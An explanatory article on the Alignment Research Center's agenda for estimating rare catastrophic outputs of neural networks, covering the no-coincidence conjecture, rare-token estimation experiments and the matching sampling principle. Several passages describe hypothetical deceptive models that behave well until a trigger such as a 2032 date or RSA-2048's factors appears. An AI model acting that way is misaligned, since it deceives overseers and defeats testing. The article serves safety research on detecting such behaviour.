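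In one sense such advice always exists. If only a tiny fraction of circuits have *P*, then "the 5,000th circuit with *P*" is a shorter description than a list of the circuit's gates. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview calls it a simple exercise to show that any strange property makes a shorter description possible. But decoding this description would require searching an astronomical number of circuits. The conjecture is that an efficient algorithm can check the advice, and that the same algorithm works for every kind of structure that could give a circuit *P*.

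One possible verifier would accept a fast program that prints *C* and is at least ten bits shorter than an ordinary description of *C*. There are so few programs this short that only a tiny fraction of random circuits can have one, so this verifier would meet the 99% condition. It is unclear whether every circuit with *P* has such a program.

### Why the verifier doesn't need a proof

ARC's verifier may accept circuits that have hits, as long as it accepts no more than 1% of random circuits, whereas a proof checker must never accept a false statement.

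For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n* with no visible pattern. The scrambled part has only 2ⁿ relevant inputs, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being a hit, so the expected number of hits is one. About 37% (1/e) of such circuits have no hits. These circuits have *P* partly by luck, and there may be no further explanation. The verifier has to accept them, so it must treat the untouched bits as a sufficient reason. It will then also accept the other 63%, which have hits. The conjecture allows this because random circuits almost never leave *n* bits untouched.

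This separates the conjecture from the well-known question of whether NP equals coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check, and coNP is the class in which every "no" answer has one. Deciding whether a circuit has *P* is in coNP, because a single hit proves that the answer is no. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. This follows from a construction that turns any formula *F* on *n* bits into a reversible circuit whose input consists of three *n*-bit blocks, *x*, *y* and *z*. The circuit leaves its input unchanged if *F*(*x*) is true and flips every bit of *z* if *F*(*x*) is false. A hit occurs exactly when *z* is all zeros and *F*(*x*) is true, so the circuit has *P* if and only if no *x* makes *F* true.

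If the verifier had to reject every circuit without *P*, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers, like most complexity theorists, believe is false. But they think allowing errors on 1% of circuits makes a big difference, because the verifier then only has to detect that a circuit is unusual in some way that could give it *P*. For the circuits built from formulas, it could accept as soon as it detected the three-block construction, without using any information about *F*.

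The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary. Neyman suspects that the conjecture would still hold if the verifier had to be right on all but an exponentially small fraction of circuits. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* gives a way to reduce the errors. Deciding whether the verifier has wrongly accepted a circuit is a problem in NP, so each circuit *C* can be efficiently converted into another circuit that lacks *P* exactly when the verifier has wrongly accepted *C*. The verifier can then require advice about the second circuit too. Circuits with *P* still pass, and some of the wrongly accepted ones may fail.

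If each round caught a tenth of the remaining errors, 88 rounds would reduce the error rate from 1% to below one in a million. But this assumes, without proof, that the conversion doesn't always produce circuits that fool the verifier again. The bound on the running time also grows very quickly with the number of rounds. The post's author leans toward thinking the conjecture is false.

### The versions ARC abandoned

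ARC first tried counting triangles in random graphs. One such graph has three groups of a million points each, and any two points from different groups are connected with probability 1/1,000. It should have about a billion triangles with one point in each group, give or take tens of thousands. More than 32 billion would be an outrageous coincidence. Some point in the first group would then have to belong to more than 32,000 triangles, when the usual number is about 1,000. The advice can be very short because it only needs to name that point, and a verifier can then confirm the excess in a single pass through the list of connections.

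A general version of this argument shows that the no-coincidence principle holds for triangles. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to the permanents of matrices. *A computational no-coincidence principle* includes this history in its comments, where ARC concludes that these settings were too simple to be interesting.

The next attempt used ordinary circuits with one output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit always outputs 1. This failed partly because many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so the behavior isn't surprising. Even where it is surprising, a verifier could run the circuit on a few pseudorandom inputs and accept if every output was 1, without needing any advice. ARC then considered circuits that turn 2*n* bits into *n* bits and never output all zeros. Sampling doesn't help here, because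 even a random function would almost never output all zeros in a modest number of trials. But random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions.

Reversible circuits appear to solve that problem too. Cryptographers conjecture that random reversible circuits of moderate depth are pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient test can tell them from random shuffles. However, an efficient test would almost never find a hit even in a random shuffle, so the usual definition, which covers only polynomial-time tests, doesn't guarantee that *P* is rare. A stronger version covering tests that take about 2ⁿ steps would guarantee it. Hilton has acknowledged that ARC would have to abandon this formulation if *P* turned out to be common.

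### Objections and attempted counterexamples

Some commenters doubted the general principle. One cited Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that some true statements have only extremely long proofs. ARC replied that a reason doesn't have to be a proof, and that the verifier doesn't use any particular proof system. The commenter answered that any system for checking heuristic arguments would have its own blind spots. That is probably true, but a blind spot is a counterexample only if it makes the verifier reject a circuit with *P*, and the verifier can accept some circuits without a full explanation of them.

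Another objection came from Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that often the only way to learn what a simple program will do is to run it. If an arbitrary program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be nothing to explain. Hilton agreed, and replied that a coincidence needs a reason only if it is too unlikely for the number of cases considered. There are 1,024 programs that take 10 bits to specify, so about 10 of them should show a behavior with a 1% probability just by chance. This test gives ARC a substitute for Gowers's requirement that a statement be natural. It excludes most everyday examples of facts that "just happen" to be true, but it doesn't prove that every sufficiently unlikely event has a reason.

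In *refuting NCP*, a set of informal notes, Westover looked for counterexamples among random logical formulas. A random formula with enough clauses almost certainly has no solution, but proving this usually takes exponentially many steps in some standard proof systems. Westover acknowledges that this example doesn't count against ARC's conjecture. A counterexample would need a surprising fact with no short explanation, and it isn't surprising that such a formula has no solution.

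Cryptography is a more promising place to look, because obfuscation can hide a program's structure. Suppose someone takes the circuit that flips every bit and obfuscates it until no efficient method can reveal how it works. The resulting circuit, *C*, has *P* but has no apparent structure that explains why. But the advice can include the original circuit and the random choices made during obfuscation. The verifier can then repeat the process and check that it produces *C*. Random circuits wouldn't pass this test, because obfuscation doesn't change behavior and random circuits don't flip every bit.

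The same reply works against any construction with a short secret that explains why the circuit has *P*, since the advice can include the secret. Nobody in the comments on ARC's post proposed a cryptographic construction that avoids this problem. Obfuscation can make an explanation practically impossible to find, but the conjecture only requires one to exist.

The reply doesn't cover a circuit that has *P* for a complicated reason that nobody put there. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson expressed this doubt in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025. He thinks that when a system has such an unlikely property, the reason may by default be "totally inscrutable and obfuscated". According to Neyman, many theoretical computer scientists believe the conjecture is false.

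It would be hard to disprove the conjecture with a specific example. A counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits, with a proof that every circuit in the family has *P*. But that proof could itself serve as the advice, so the verifier could accept them all. Neyman noted that one could get around this by showing that every verifier must miss some circuit, without identifying which one.

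ARC's direct evidence is limited. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the ones with property *P* had very obvious structure. This somewhat supports the conjecture, but small circuits have little room for a complicated reason why *P* holds, and a trained network has far more. The main argument is still the intuition behind Gowers's principle, that something with a chance of e^(−2ⁿ) doesn't happen by accident.

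### From circuits to neural networks

The conjecture matters to ARC because a trained network also has a very unlikely property. Its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is far lower than it would be with random weights. ARC hopes to explain this low loss completely, down to memorized facts such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". If some surprising facts about circuits had no explanation that an efficient algorithm could use, there would be little reason to expect every surprising fact about networks to have one.

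Aaronson discussed a version of the conjecture for networks that take 2*n* bits as input and output *n* numbers. The unlikely property is that every input produces at least one positive number. If positive and negative numbers are equally likely, each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing only negative ones. With 2²ⁿ inputs, the probability that none of them does so is again about e^(−2ⁿ). Aaronson suggested treating an all-negative output as catastrophic, which makes the question similar to whether an AI assistant ever does something catastrophic.

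This calculation assumes that a random network gives nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs, but many random networks don't. John Dunbar, an undergraduate working with Aaronson, studied when the assumption holds. Their paper *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the nonlinear function *φ* averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. The ReLU averages about 0.4, so a deep random ReLU network tends to compute nearly the same output for every input, and the property is no longer a meaningful coincidence. Subtracting that average from the ReLU fixes the problem.

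Dunbar and Aaronson's result relies on approximations from earlier work on wide networks. The remaining dependence between outputs shrinks only in proportion to 1/width, but the probability calculation seems to need it to be exponentially small, which may require an exponentially wide network. Dunbar and Aaronson state a conjecture for such networks, with the same polynomial-time verifier and 99% condition, but take no position on whether it is true.

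A commenter on ARC's post proposed a version closer to a language model, in which the property is that a transformer has a low average loss on text from a random process. This seems to have the same weakness as ARC's second attempt, because a verifier could estimate the average loss by running the model on pseudorandom samples. *P* avoids this weakness because it concerns events too rare to find by sampling, and a dangerous model's failures might also be that rare.

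Even a verifier that satisfied the conjecture would not be a safety test. It could accept the circuits that leave *n* bits untouched, although 63% of them have hits, and it wouldn't estimate the number of hits. Polynomial limits on advice length and running time are also too loose for practical use. ARC thinks the conjecture is probably true even when the advice is only slightly longer than a description of the circuit, and that version would be much more useful.

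### What a proof or disproof would change

ARC doesn't expect a proof of the conjecture. Its researchers think that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has *P* purely by chance. They think finding a particular verifier that probably works is more realistic. Such a verifier could be a major step toward the general heuristic estimator that ARC failed to build, since the advice would be a heuristic argument written in a formal language. But it might also work through some trick unrelated to explanations, as the sampling verifier did in the earlier version of the conjecture, in which case ARC would revise the conjecture.

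An unconditional disproof is just as unlikely soon. If NP equaled coNP, every circuit with *P* would have a short proof of it, and the conjecture would be true as long as *P* is rare. A disproof would therefore show that NP and coNP differ, which complexity theorists have been trying to prove for decades. A disproof that relied on a standard cryptographic assumption would be more realistic and nearly as damaging. ARC has said that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. It would first have to check whether the conjecture failed because of its wording, though it considers an uninteresting proof more likely than an uninteresting counterexample.

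The conjecture is still open, and ARC had not worked on it directly for some time when Neyman published it. He described ARC's belief in it as at least partly "load-bearing" for the overall agenda. ARC's 2026 overview still relies on the informal principle. When an estimate that works on random networks is badly wrong about a particular network, ARC assumes that some structure in the weights is responsible and that advice could correct the estimate. The lack of a proof is little evidence about whether this is true, because ARC never expected one. In the overview, ARC is more concerned about the lack of simple examples in which someone has found the structure and used it to repair the estimate, and warns that continued failure to find such examples would be "a huge red flag".

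## Estimating the probability of outputs too rare to sample

ARC wants explanations of networks mainly so that it can estimate how often rare events happen. In 2024, before it published the no-coincidence conjecture, it tested simple versions of this idea on small language models. For a model *M*, an input distribution *D* and a rule *C* that returns 1 for bad outputs and 0 for all others, low probability estimation means estimating

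Pr(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1), with *x* drawn from *D*,

when this probability is far below 1/*N* for any number of runs *N* that the developer can afford.

### How a developer would use the estimate

In ARC's plan, *C* is the catastrophe detector, and the developer trains the model to lower the estimated probability that *C* returns 1. If the estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, gradient descent can lower it directly. ARC assumes that running the detector on every output after training would take too much compute. Blocking an output could also be dangerous in an emergency if there were no safe action to take instead.

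Adversarial training tries to lower the same probability, but it needs an actual input on which the model misbehaves. With a good estimator, the red team would only need a distribution that includes such inputs with some small probability. In his talk on the assistant that misbehaves in 2032, Hilton suggested that a red team that can't guess who will be president could fill in the name and other uncertain details at random. A tiny fraction of the forged articles might then convince the model, and the estimator would have to detect this from the weights even if nobody generated a convincing one. The red team might even specify a distribution it can't sample from, such as all inputs whose hash begins with a long run of zeros.

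### The test on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested four estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. These models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit as the output. The "bad" event was the model outputting one particular token, such as "tree".

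The prompts came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code ending in a colon, English words and Spanish words. Each prompt had 21 to 34 tokens, which were drawn independently apart from a few fixed ones. The prompts therefore read like shuffled text, and the exact probability of any prompt is easy to calculate.

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random prompts from each distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs per target, so direct sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

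If the true probability is *p* and the estimate is *q*, the score is the Itakura–Saito loss,

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

The Itakura–Saito loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low, however small *p* is. Squared error would be nearly zero in all three cases. But the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several methods often gave. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every estimate *x* to *axᶜ* + *b*, choosing the constants for each method and distribution to fit the true probabilities. To limit overfitting, they scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens.

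### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and corrects for the change. If a prompt *x* has probability *p*(*x*) under the original distribution and *r*(*x*) under the new one, each prompt that triggers the event counts as *p*(*x*)/*r*(*x*) instead of 1. The estimate is the total of these weights divided by the number of runs.

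For example, suppose a model outputs "tree" only if three particular positions in the prompt all contain "oak", which appears in each with probability 1/1,000. The true probability of "tree" is one in a billion. Now draw prompts in which each of these positions contains "oak" half the time. About one run in eight produces "tree", and each of these counts as

(1/1,000)³ ÷ (1/2)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹.

If 120 out of 1,000 runs produce "tree", the estimate is 120 × 8 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 1,000 = 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 4% too low. The typical error with 1,000 runs is about 8%. Direct sampling would need about 140 billion runs to be as accurate.

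The new distribution has to cover all the main ways to trigger the event. Suppose three "elms" also produce "tree", and "elm" was originally as common as "oak". The true probability is now two in a billion. Making "oak" so common has made every other token about half as common, so 1,000 runs will almost certainly include no prompt with three "elms", and the estimate will be about half the true value. The method is still right on average, because about one in eight million sets of 1,000 runs will include such a prompt, which counts as 8 and raises the estimate to 0.008.

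Wu and Hilton tried two ways to choose the new distribution. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes a token more likely if it tends to raise the target's logit. It measures this with gradients, which show how the logit responds to small changes in the input, and it updates the distribution after every 256 prompts. Because it treats each position separately, it misses interactions, such as a logit that is high only when the last two tokens match.

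Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such interactions because it favors whole prompts that give the target a high logit. It takes a random walk through possible prompts, changing one token at a time and using gradients to propose replacements. Wu and Hilton adapted this search from an algorithm for jailbreaking language models.

### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random prompts, fits a probability distribution to the model's activations or logits, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event. It doesn't search for prompts that trigger the event.

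The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit on each prompt. Suppose this gap averages 12, with a standard deviation of 2. The model outputs the target when the gap closes to zero, which is six standard deviations from the average. If the gap follows a Gaussian distribution, the chance of that is about one in a billion. Wu and Hilton used a slightly more flexible formula. But according to Hilton, Gaussians that fitted most of the data did not fit the tails, which determine the probability of rare outputs.

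Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) relies on the presumption of independence instead. It splits the network's last hidden layer, 512 numbers that determine the logits, into two uncorrelated parts, *a* and *b*. It then combines the *a* from each prompt with the *b* from every prompt, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the fraction of these combinations that would make the model output the target. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

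For example, suppose the model outputs the target only when *a* and *b* are both unusually large, and each is that large on one prompt in 10,000. If *a* and *b* are independent, the target has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and 65,536 runs will almost certainly not produce it. But those runs will include six or seven large values of *a* and about as many of *b*. Pairing every value of *a* with every value of *b* gives 4.3 billion combinations, and both values are large in about 43 of them, which gives the correct probability of 10⁻⁸.

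The extra combinations would not help if the output depended on only *a* or only *b*. Dependence on *b* alone is a real danger, because *a* is a single direction and *b* covers the other 511. Wu and Hilton therefore chose for *a* the direction in which the smallest departure from average activations would produce the target.

### Why the search methods won

The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The "best constant" gives the same estimate for every token and stands in for direct sampling.

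| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Even the best method gave rough estimates. On the largest model, MHIS had a loss of 1.48, the same as an estimate that is 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low. QLD had a lower loss than the constant at every model size, but the gap shrank from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four. QLD had the lowest loss of any method in only one of the 24 pairs of model and distribution, which was Spanish words in the one-layer model.

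When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, it improved but leveled off before it matched importance sampling. More runs would have fixed an uneven split between *a* and *b*, so the main problem was the independence assumption. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still be dependent, for example if *b* varies more whenever *a* is large.

This was a disappointing result for ARC, but a limited test of its theory. QLD uses only the last hidden layer, and Hilton has said ARC hopes for methods that use far more of a network's structure. The setup also suited importance sampling, because the models were small and the independent tokens made the importance weights easy to calculate. But one might expect a crude independence assumption to work fairly well under these conditions too. QLD did have one practical advantage, because it could reuse the same 65,536 runs for every target token, while ITGIS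 and MHIS had to start again for each.

ARC still prefers methods that don't search for inputs. If a model output a 256-bit hash of its prompt, importance sampling would return zero for any chosen output, but treating the hash as random would give a good estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate also adds little to adversarial training, since both amount to finding bad inputs and training on them. QLD doesn't correspond to any red-teaming method, so training against a more accurate method of the same kind might remove behavior that no red team could find.

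### Later work on rare behavior

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) objected to the way Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates, because a developer wouldn't know the true probabilities needed to fit the constants. They designed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and used it to score unadjusted estimates for the same models and distributions. ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate.

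Their own method, GA-AMLS, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of simulated activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target. It then copies the survivors, changes them at random, and repeats the process until the target has the highest logit. If a tenth of the population survives each of nine rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁹.

With a loss that penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat all the earlier methods on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD beat GA-AMLS when the loss penalized underestimates much more, because QLD's errors were mostly overestimates, so a developer screening for catastrophes might reasonably prefer it.

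Activation-based methods did better here than in Wu and Hilton's results, but GA-AMLS is still a form of sampling and doesn't explain why the event occurs. It draws activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary prompts, which may be wrong in the tail, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible prompt. The true probabilities are also uncertain, because a token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives its measured frequency a standard error of nearly 50%. Parulekar and Liu found that this error was small compared with the errors of the methods.

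Other researchers have studied more realistic outputs by working on different versions of the problem. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method of Angell and colleagues estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt when its answers vary at random. It steers the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then uses importance sampling to correct for the steering. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each query in a limited set is to produce some behavior. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to forecast the risk when a model receives far more queries. *Rare event analysis of large language models* (Dorman and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk to sample unusual complete answers.

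These methods handle whole answers, which Wu and Hilton's experiments did not. But they rely on the prompts and answers that someone tries, so they could easily miss an assistant that waits for 2032. ARC's 2026 algorithms for random MLPs can estimate the probability of some rare events without running the network on any inputs, but only in untrained networks.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a year, doubts that low probability estimation as ARC pursues it will ever be useful. ARC recommends his posts, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Low Probability Estimation* (Matolcsi, 2025) discusses two uses for the estimates.

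A developer might want to predict how often a model will fail after release. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying the rates gives an estimated failure rate of 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write unkind prompts may also write untrue ones, and the weights may not represent this correlation. ARC answers that the estimate only has to reflect information contained in the model. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but points out that the model probably contains no information about how often users will provoke it, so the estimate would be a poor forecast.

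He is more hopeful about using the estimate only as a number to lower in training, and thinks experiments with much simpler tools could be useful. But for ARC's more ambitious version, a red team would have to describe a distribution of realistic prompts without any example of the misbehavior. The estimate would also have to stay reliable while training pushed it down, or the model might learn to exploit its errors.

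Some triggers might be impossible for a red team to cover. In an example that Matolcsi credits to Christiano, a deceptive model behaves well until a prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor today. Checking the factors is easy, so the model would recognize them. But any distribution the red team could construct would give them an astronomically small probability, so their effect on training would be too small to distinguish from noise.

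Hilton's suggestion of specifying a distribution that nobody can sample from might help here, since the red team could ask about all prompts that contain the correct factors. That would work only if the team guessed which puzzle triggers the model, and there are countless possible puzzles. The Alignment Research Center concedes that broader distributions won't catch every case of deceptive alignment. It hopes eventually to understand the inputs a model will receive as well as the model does.

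Matolcsi worries most that the estimation may be impossible. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and trying to estimate the probability that it responds with at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in a vast number of unlikely ways, and he doesn't see how anyone could estimate their total probability. If ChatGPT could also search the web, the estimate would depend on what it found there.

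ARC doesn't claim to estimate every such probability accurately. The tail-risk post illustrates ARC's standard with logical formulas made of many clauses. Each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold, so a random assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies it with probability ⅞. Nobody knows an efficient way to count the assignments that satisfy a whole formula. Treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of (⅞)ᵐ for *m* clauses. But if 20 of them include the condition that *A* is true, the half of all assignments that make *A* true satisfy all 20, which raises the estimate about sevenfold.

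For a formula chosen at random, (⅞)ᵐ is right on average, and ARC considers it good enough. It could be badly wrong for a formula that someone chose because it had many solutions, but the estimator could also use the information that guided that choice. ARC hopes to treat networks the same way, starting with an estimate for random weights and updating it with the information that training used to change those weights.

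The formula example gives ARC's standard a clear meaning when the selection is simple. Matolcsi says that even after a year at ARC he can't explain what training "knows" about the chance of a particular ending to a 100-word story. The standard might instead refer to the probability that a deceptive model assigns to its own trigger. Extracting that number would be useful, but he thinks doing so is just the ELK problem again. The model would calculate the number while planning, so tracking its behavior over a distribution of inputs seems to him the wrong way to find it.

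A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's tail-risk post worried that an estimator would miss correlations. Networks often combine many clues to the same fact, like the three signals in the 2032 example, and treating the clues as independent makes the estimate too low by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of clues. An estimator can also overestimate the probability, for example if a model makes up fake weapon instructions for a novel but would never give real ones.

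The commenter acknowledged that another algorithm might be able to recover the network's understanding, since training had produced it by a purely algorithmic process, but thought this fairly unlikely. The post's author agreed that everything working out as hoped was "not that likely", and was open to learning some of the relationships from experiments. In his 2025 talk, Hilton said that a practical method would also have to cover models that write and run programs, and admitted that this sounded "scarily ambitious". By then ARC had gone back to small MLPs with random weights, which contain no learned structure for an estimator to miss.

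## The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC put aside its search for a general theory of heuristic arguments and adopted the measurable goal of estimating a network's average output more accurately than random sampling does with the same computation. Until then, according to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, it had no benchmark for when an estimation method was good enough. Hilton similarly says that ARC had tried to define a good explanation by criteria such as bits of surprise, but that it was hard to justify those particular criteria. An explanation that lets an algorithm beat sampling has an obvious use. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor writes that ELK, part of the older agenda, made philosophical sense to them, but that they had trouble thinking of concrete experiments to run on current models.

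The new goal depends on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle (MSP). Under this conjecture, whenever random sampling can estimate an average, a mechanistic estimator can estimate it at least as accurately with the same amount of computation, though it may need advice about the system's structure.

### The two versions

In the average-case version, *M*(*c*, *x*) is the output of a system on a random input *x*, and *c* is a random instance of the system, such as a network's weights. For every architecture there should be an estimator *G* that reads *c* and, for any number of runs *N*, meets three conditions:

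- It takes no longer than *N* runs of the system, up to a constant factor.
- Its squared error, averaged over *c*, satisfies 𝔼_*c*[(*G*(*c*) − 𝔼_*x*[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ 𝔼_*c*[Var_*x* *M*(*c*, *x*)] / *N*.
- It is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the error of Monte Carlo sampling with *N* runs, *σ*²/*N*, averaged over instances. An estimator can therefore do badly on a few unusual networks and still satisfy the inequality.

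The worst-case version adds parameters *θ*, which can take any values, including those that training produces or an adversary picks. For every *θ*, there should be some advice, at most a constant factor longer than *θ*, that lets the estimator meet the same conditions. Here *c* is a random context, such as the first part of a prompt.

ARC's first attempt at this version was trivial because it had no context, so the advice could state the average output. With 100 bits of context there are about 10³⁰ averages to estimate, far too many to list, so the advice has to describe the network in a way that helps with most of them. ARC doesn't require accuracy in every context, because a context could contain a complicated program that advice written beforehand couldn't explain. The principle is only that good advice exists, and ARC's hope of learning it during training is a further conjecture.

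### What "mechanistic" rules out

Monte Carlo sampling itself meets the conditions on time and error, so the principle has content only because the estimator must be mechanistic. ARC has no full definition of that word. Mike Winer, who wrote the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, admits this and offers a rule instead: never assume, for any object, that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. He lists four inferences that the rule forbids:

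- A model's loss was low on 100 random inputs, so its average loss is low.
- Two neurons in different layers were correlated on 100 inputs, so they are correlated in general.
- The two neurons were correlated on 100 samples from a mechanistically calculated description of an earlier layer, so they are correlated in general.
- A very complicated object, built mechanistically from the model, had a certain average on 100 samples, so that is its true average.

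The rules about mechanistically calculated objects stop an estimator from working out a few layers by deduction and sampling the rest. The list excludes ARC's own example of three independent one-in-a-million events, at least if the developer measures each rate by sampling before multiplying them. It also excludes QLD, the method from the 2024 experiments that recombined parts of sampled activations.

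This strictness is meant to address deceptive alignment. If a model behaves well whenever anyone tests it, its components may do so too. Winer wants to break a network into pieces that are too simple to be dangerous and can't "conspire". Studying one neuron at a time would fail, because deception would depend on how the neurons interact. Many of ARC's algorithms instead build an estimate from terms that, as far as anyone can tell, are uncorrelated.

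Hilton says that ARC's researchers can confidently classify most methods as mechanistic or not, with very few edge cases left, but can't yet write down a definition that others could apply. So although anyone can check whether an algorithm beats sampling, deciding whether it does so mechanistically still depends partly on ARC's judgment.

### An example from number theory

Winer illustrates the rule with the Liouville function *λ*. *λ*(*n*) is +1 if *n* has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. *λ*(12) is −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors. The task is to estimate the average of *λ* over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion) after evaluating it at only *m* of them.

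Suppose *m* is 1,000, and *λ* is +1 at 530 of these numbers and −1 at 470, so the values add up to 60. The sampling estimator divides this sum by *m*, which gives 0.06, while the mechanistic estimator divides it by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000006.

The sampling estimator assumes that the other billion values resemble the 1,000 sampled. The mechanistic estimator assumes that *λ* is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. The mechanistic estimate starts at zero, and each new value moves it by about a billionth.

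If these assumptions hold, the sum of all 2³⁰ values is typically around 2¹⁵, and the true average is around 2⁻¹⁵, or 0.00003. The mechanistic estimate has a typical error of that size. The sampling estimate has a typical error of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, which is a thousand times larger. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the assumptions, because guessing zero without using the 1,000 evaluations would be just as accurate.

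Mathematicians have proved that *λ* is +1 half the time in the long run, but nobody has proved that its values are unrelated. Winer says this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, but the hypothesis is equivalent to a weaker statement, that the sum of the first *n* values grows hardly faster than √*n*. The weaker statement is enough for this estimate.

The mechanistic estimator could do terribly on a different function. If 53% of the values were +1, sampling would soon find the true average of 0.06, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until it had evaluated a large part of the billion numbers. ARC claims that such a bias would have a reason, which someone could supply as advice.

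The estimator may choose its 1,000 numbers at random, because the choice only determines which numbers it examines. It breaks the rule only if it draws conclusions about numbers it hasn't examined.

### Why advice should be enough

ARC's intuition is that a system's behavior comes partly from structure, which advice can describe, and partly from leftover randomness, which an estimator can work through case by case. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple calculation suggests 50%. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. With 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, a difference of one percentage point is far too large to be an accident unless something about the circuit makes many of its outputs agree.

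One possible reason is that several gates share an input. For the circuit (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) AND (*x*₂ AND *x*₃), treating the two halves as independent gives 1/16, but the true average is 1/8. Advice that identifies the shared *x*₂ corrects the estimate without running the circuit.

Alternatively, only ten of the 100 bits might affect the output. There are then just 1,024 different cases, few enough that an average of 49% could easily be luck. The advice only has to identify the ten bits, not explain the average, because the estimator can then run the circuit on all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer.

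If the estimator has time for only 512 runs, it can check half the cases and assume 50% for the others. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. This modest gain is why ARC claims only to match sampling in general. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling everywhere to do much better on trained networks, because they have far more structure. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the principle.

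### Products of random functions

ARC has made the most progress on the average-case version. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, by Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, studies systems that multiply *k* simple functions of the same input:

*M*(*c*, *x*) = *F*(*c*₁, *x*) · *F*(*c*₂, *x*) · … · *F*(*c*ₖ, *x*).

If every factor is 0 or 1, the average is the probability that *k* random conditions all hold. This form covers several well-known problems:

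- **Half-spaces.** Each condition says that *x* lies on a given side of a random plane through the origin. The average is the probability that all *k* outputs of a one-layer ReLU network are positive.
- **3-SAT.** Each condition is a random clause of a logical formula, and the average is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the whole formula.
- **Permanents.** Each *x* is one of the choices of entries that define the permanent of a random matrix. The average product is the permanent divided by the number of choices.

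Multiplying out all the factors exactly would usually take exponential time. The method, called deduction–projection, brings in one factor at a time and replaces the result with a simpler approximation before bringing in the next. ARC's algorithm for random MLPs has the same form.

Two half-spaces illustrate this. The crudest approximation replaces each half-space with its probability, the constant ½, so the estimated probability of their intersection is ½ × ½ = 0.25. This is the presumption of independence. A linear approximation also includes the direction each half-space faces. If the unit vectors that define the half-spaces have a dot product of 0.3, the half-spaces face partly the same way and overlap more than independent events would. The linear estimate is then 0.25 + 0.3/(2π) ≈ 0.2977, close to the true probability of 0.2985.

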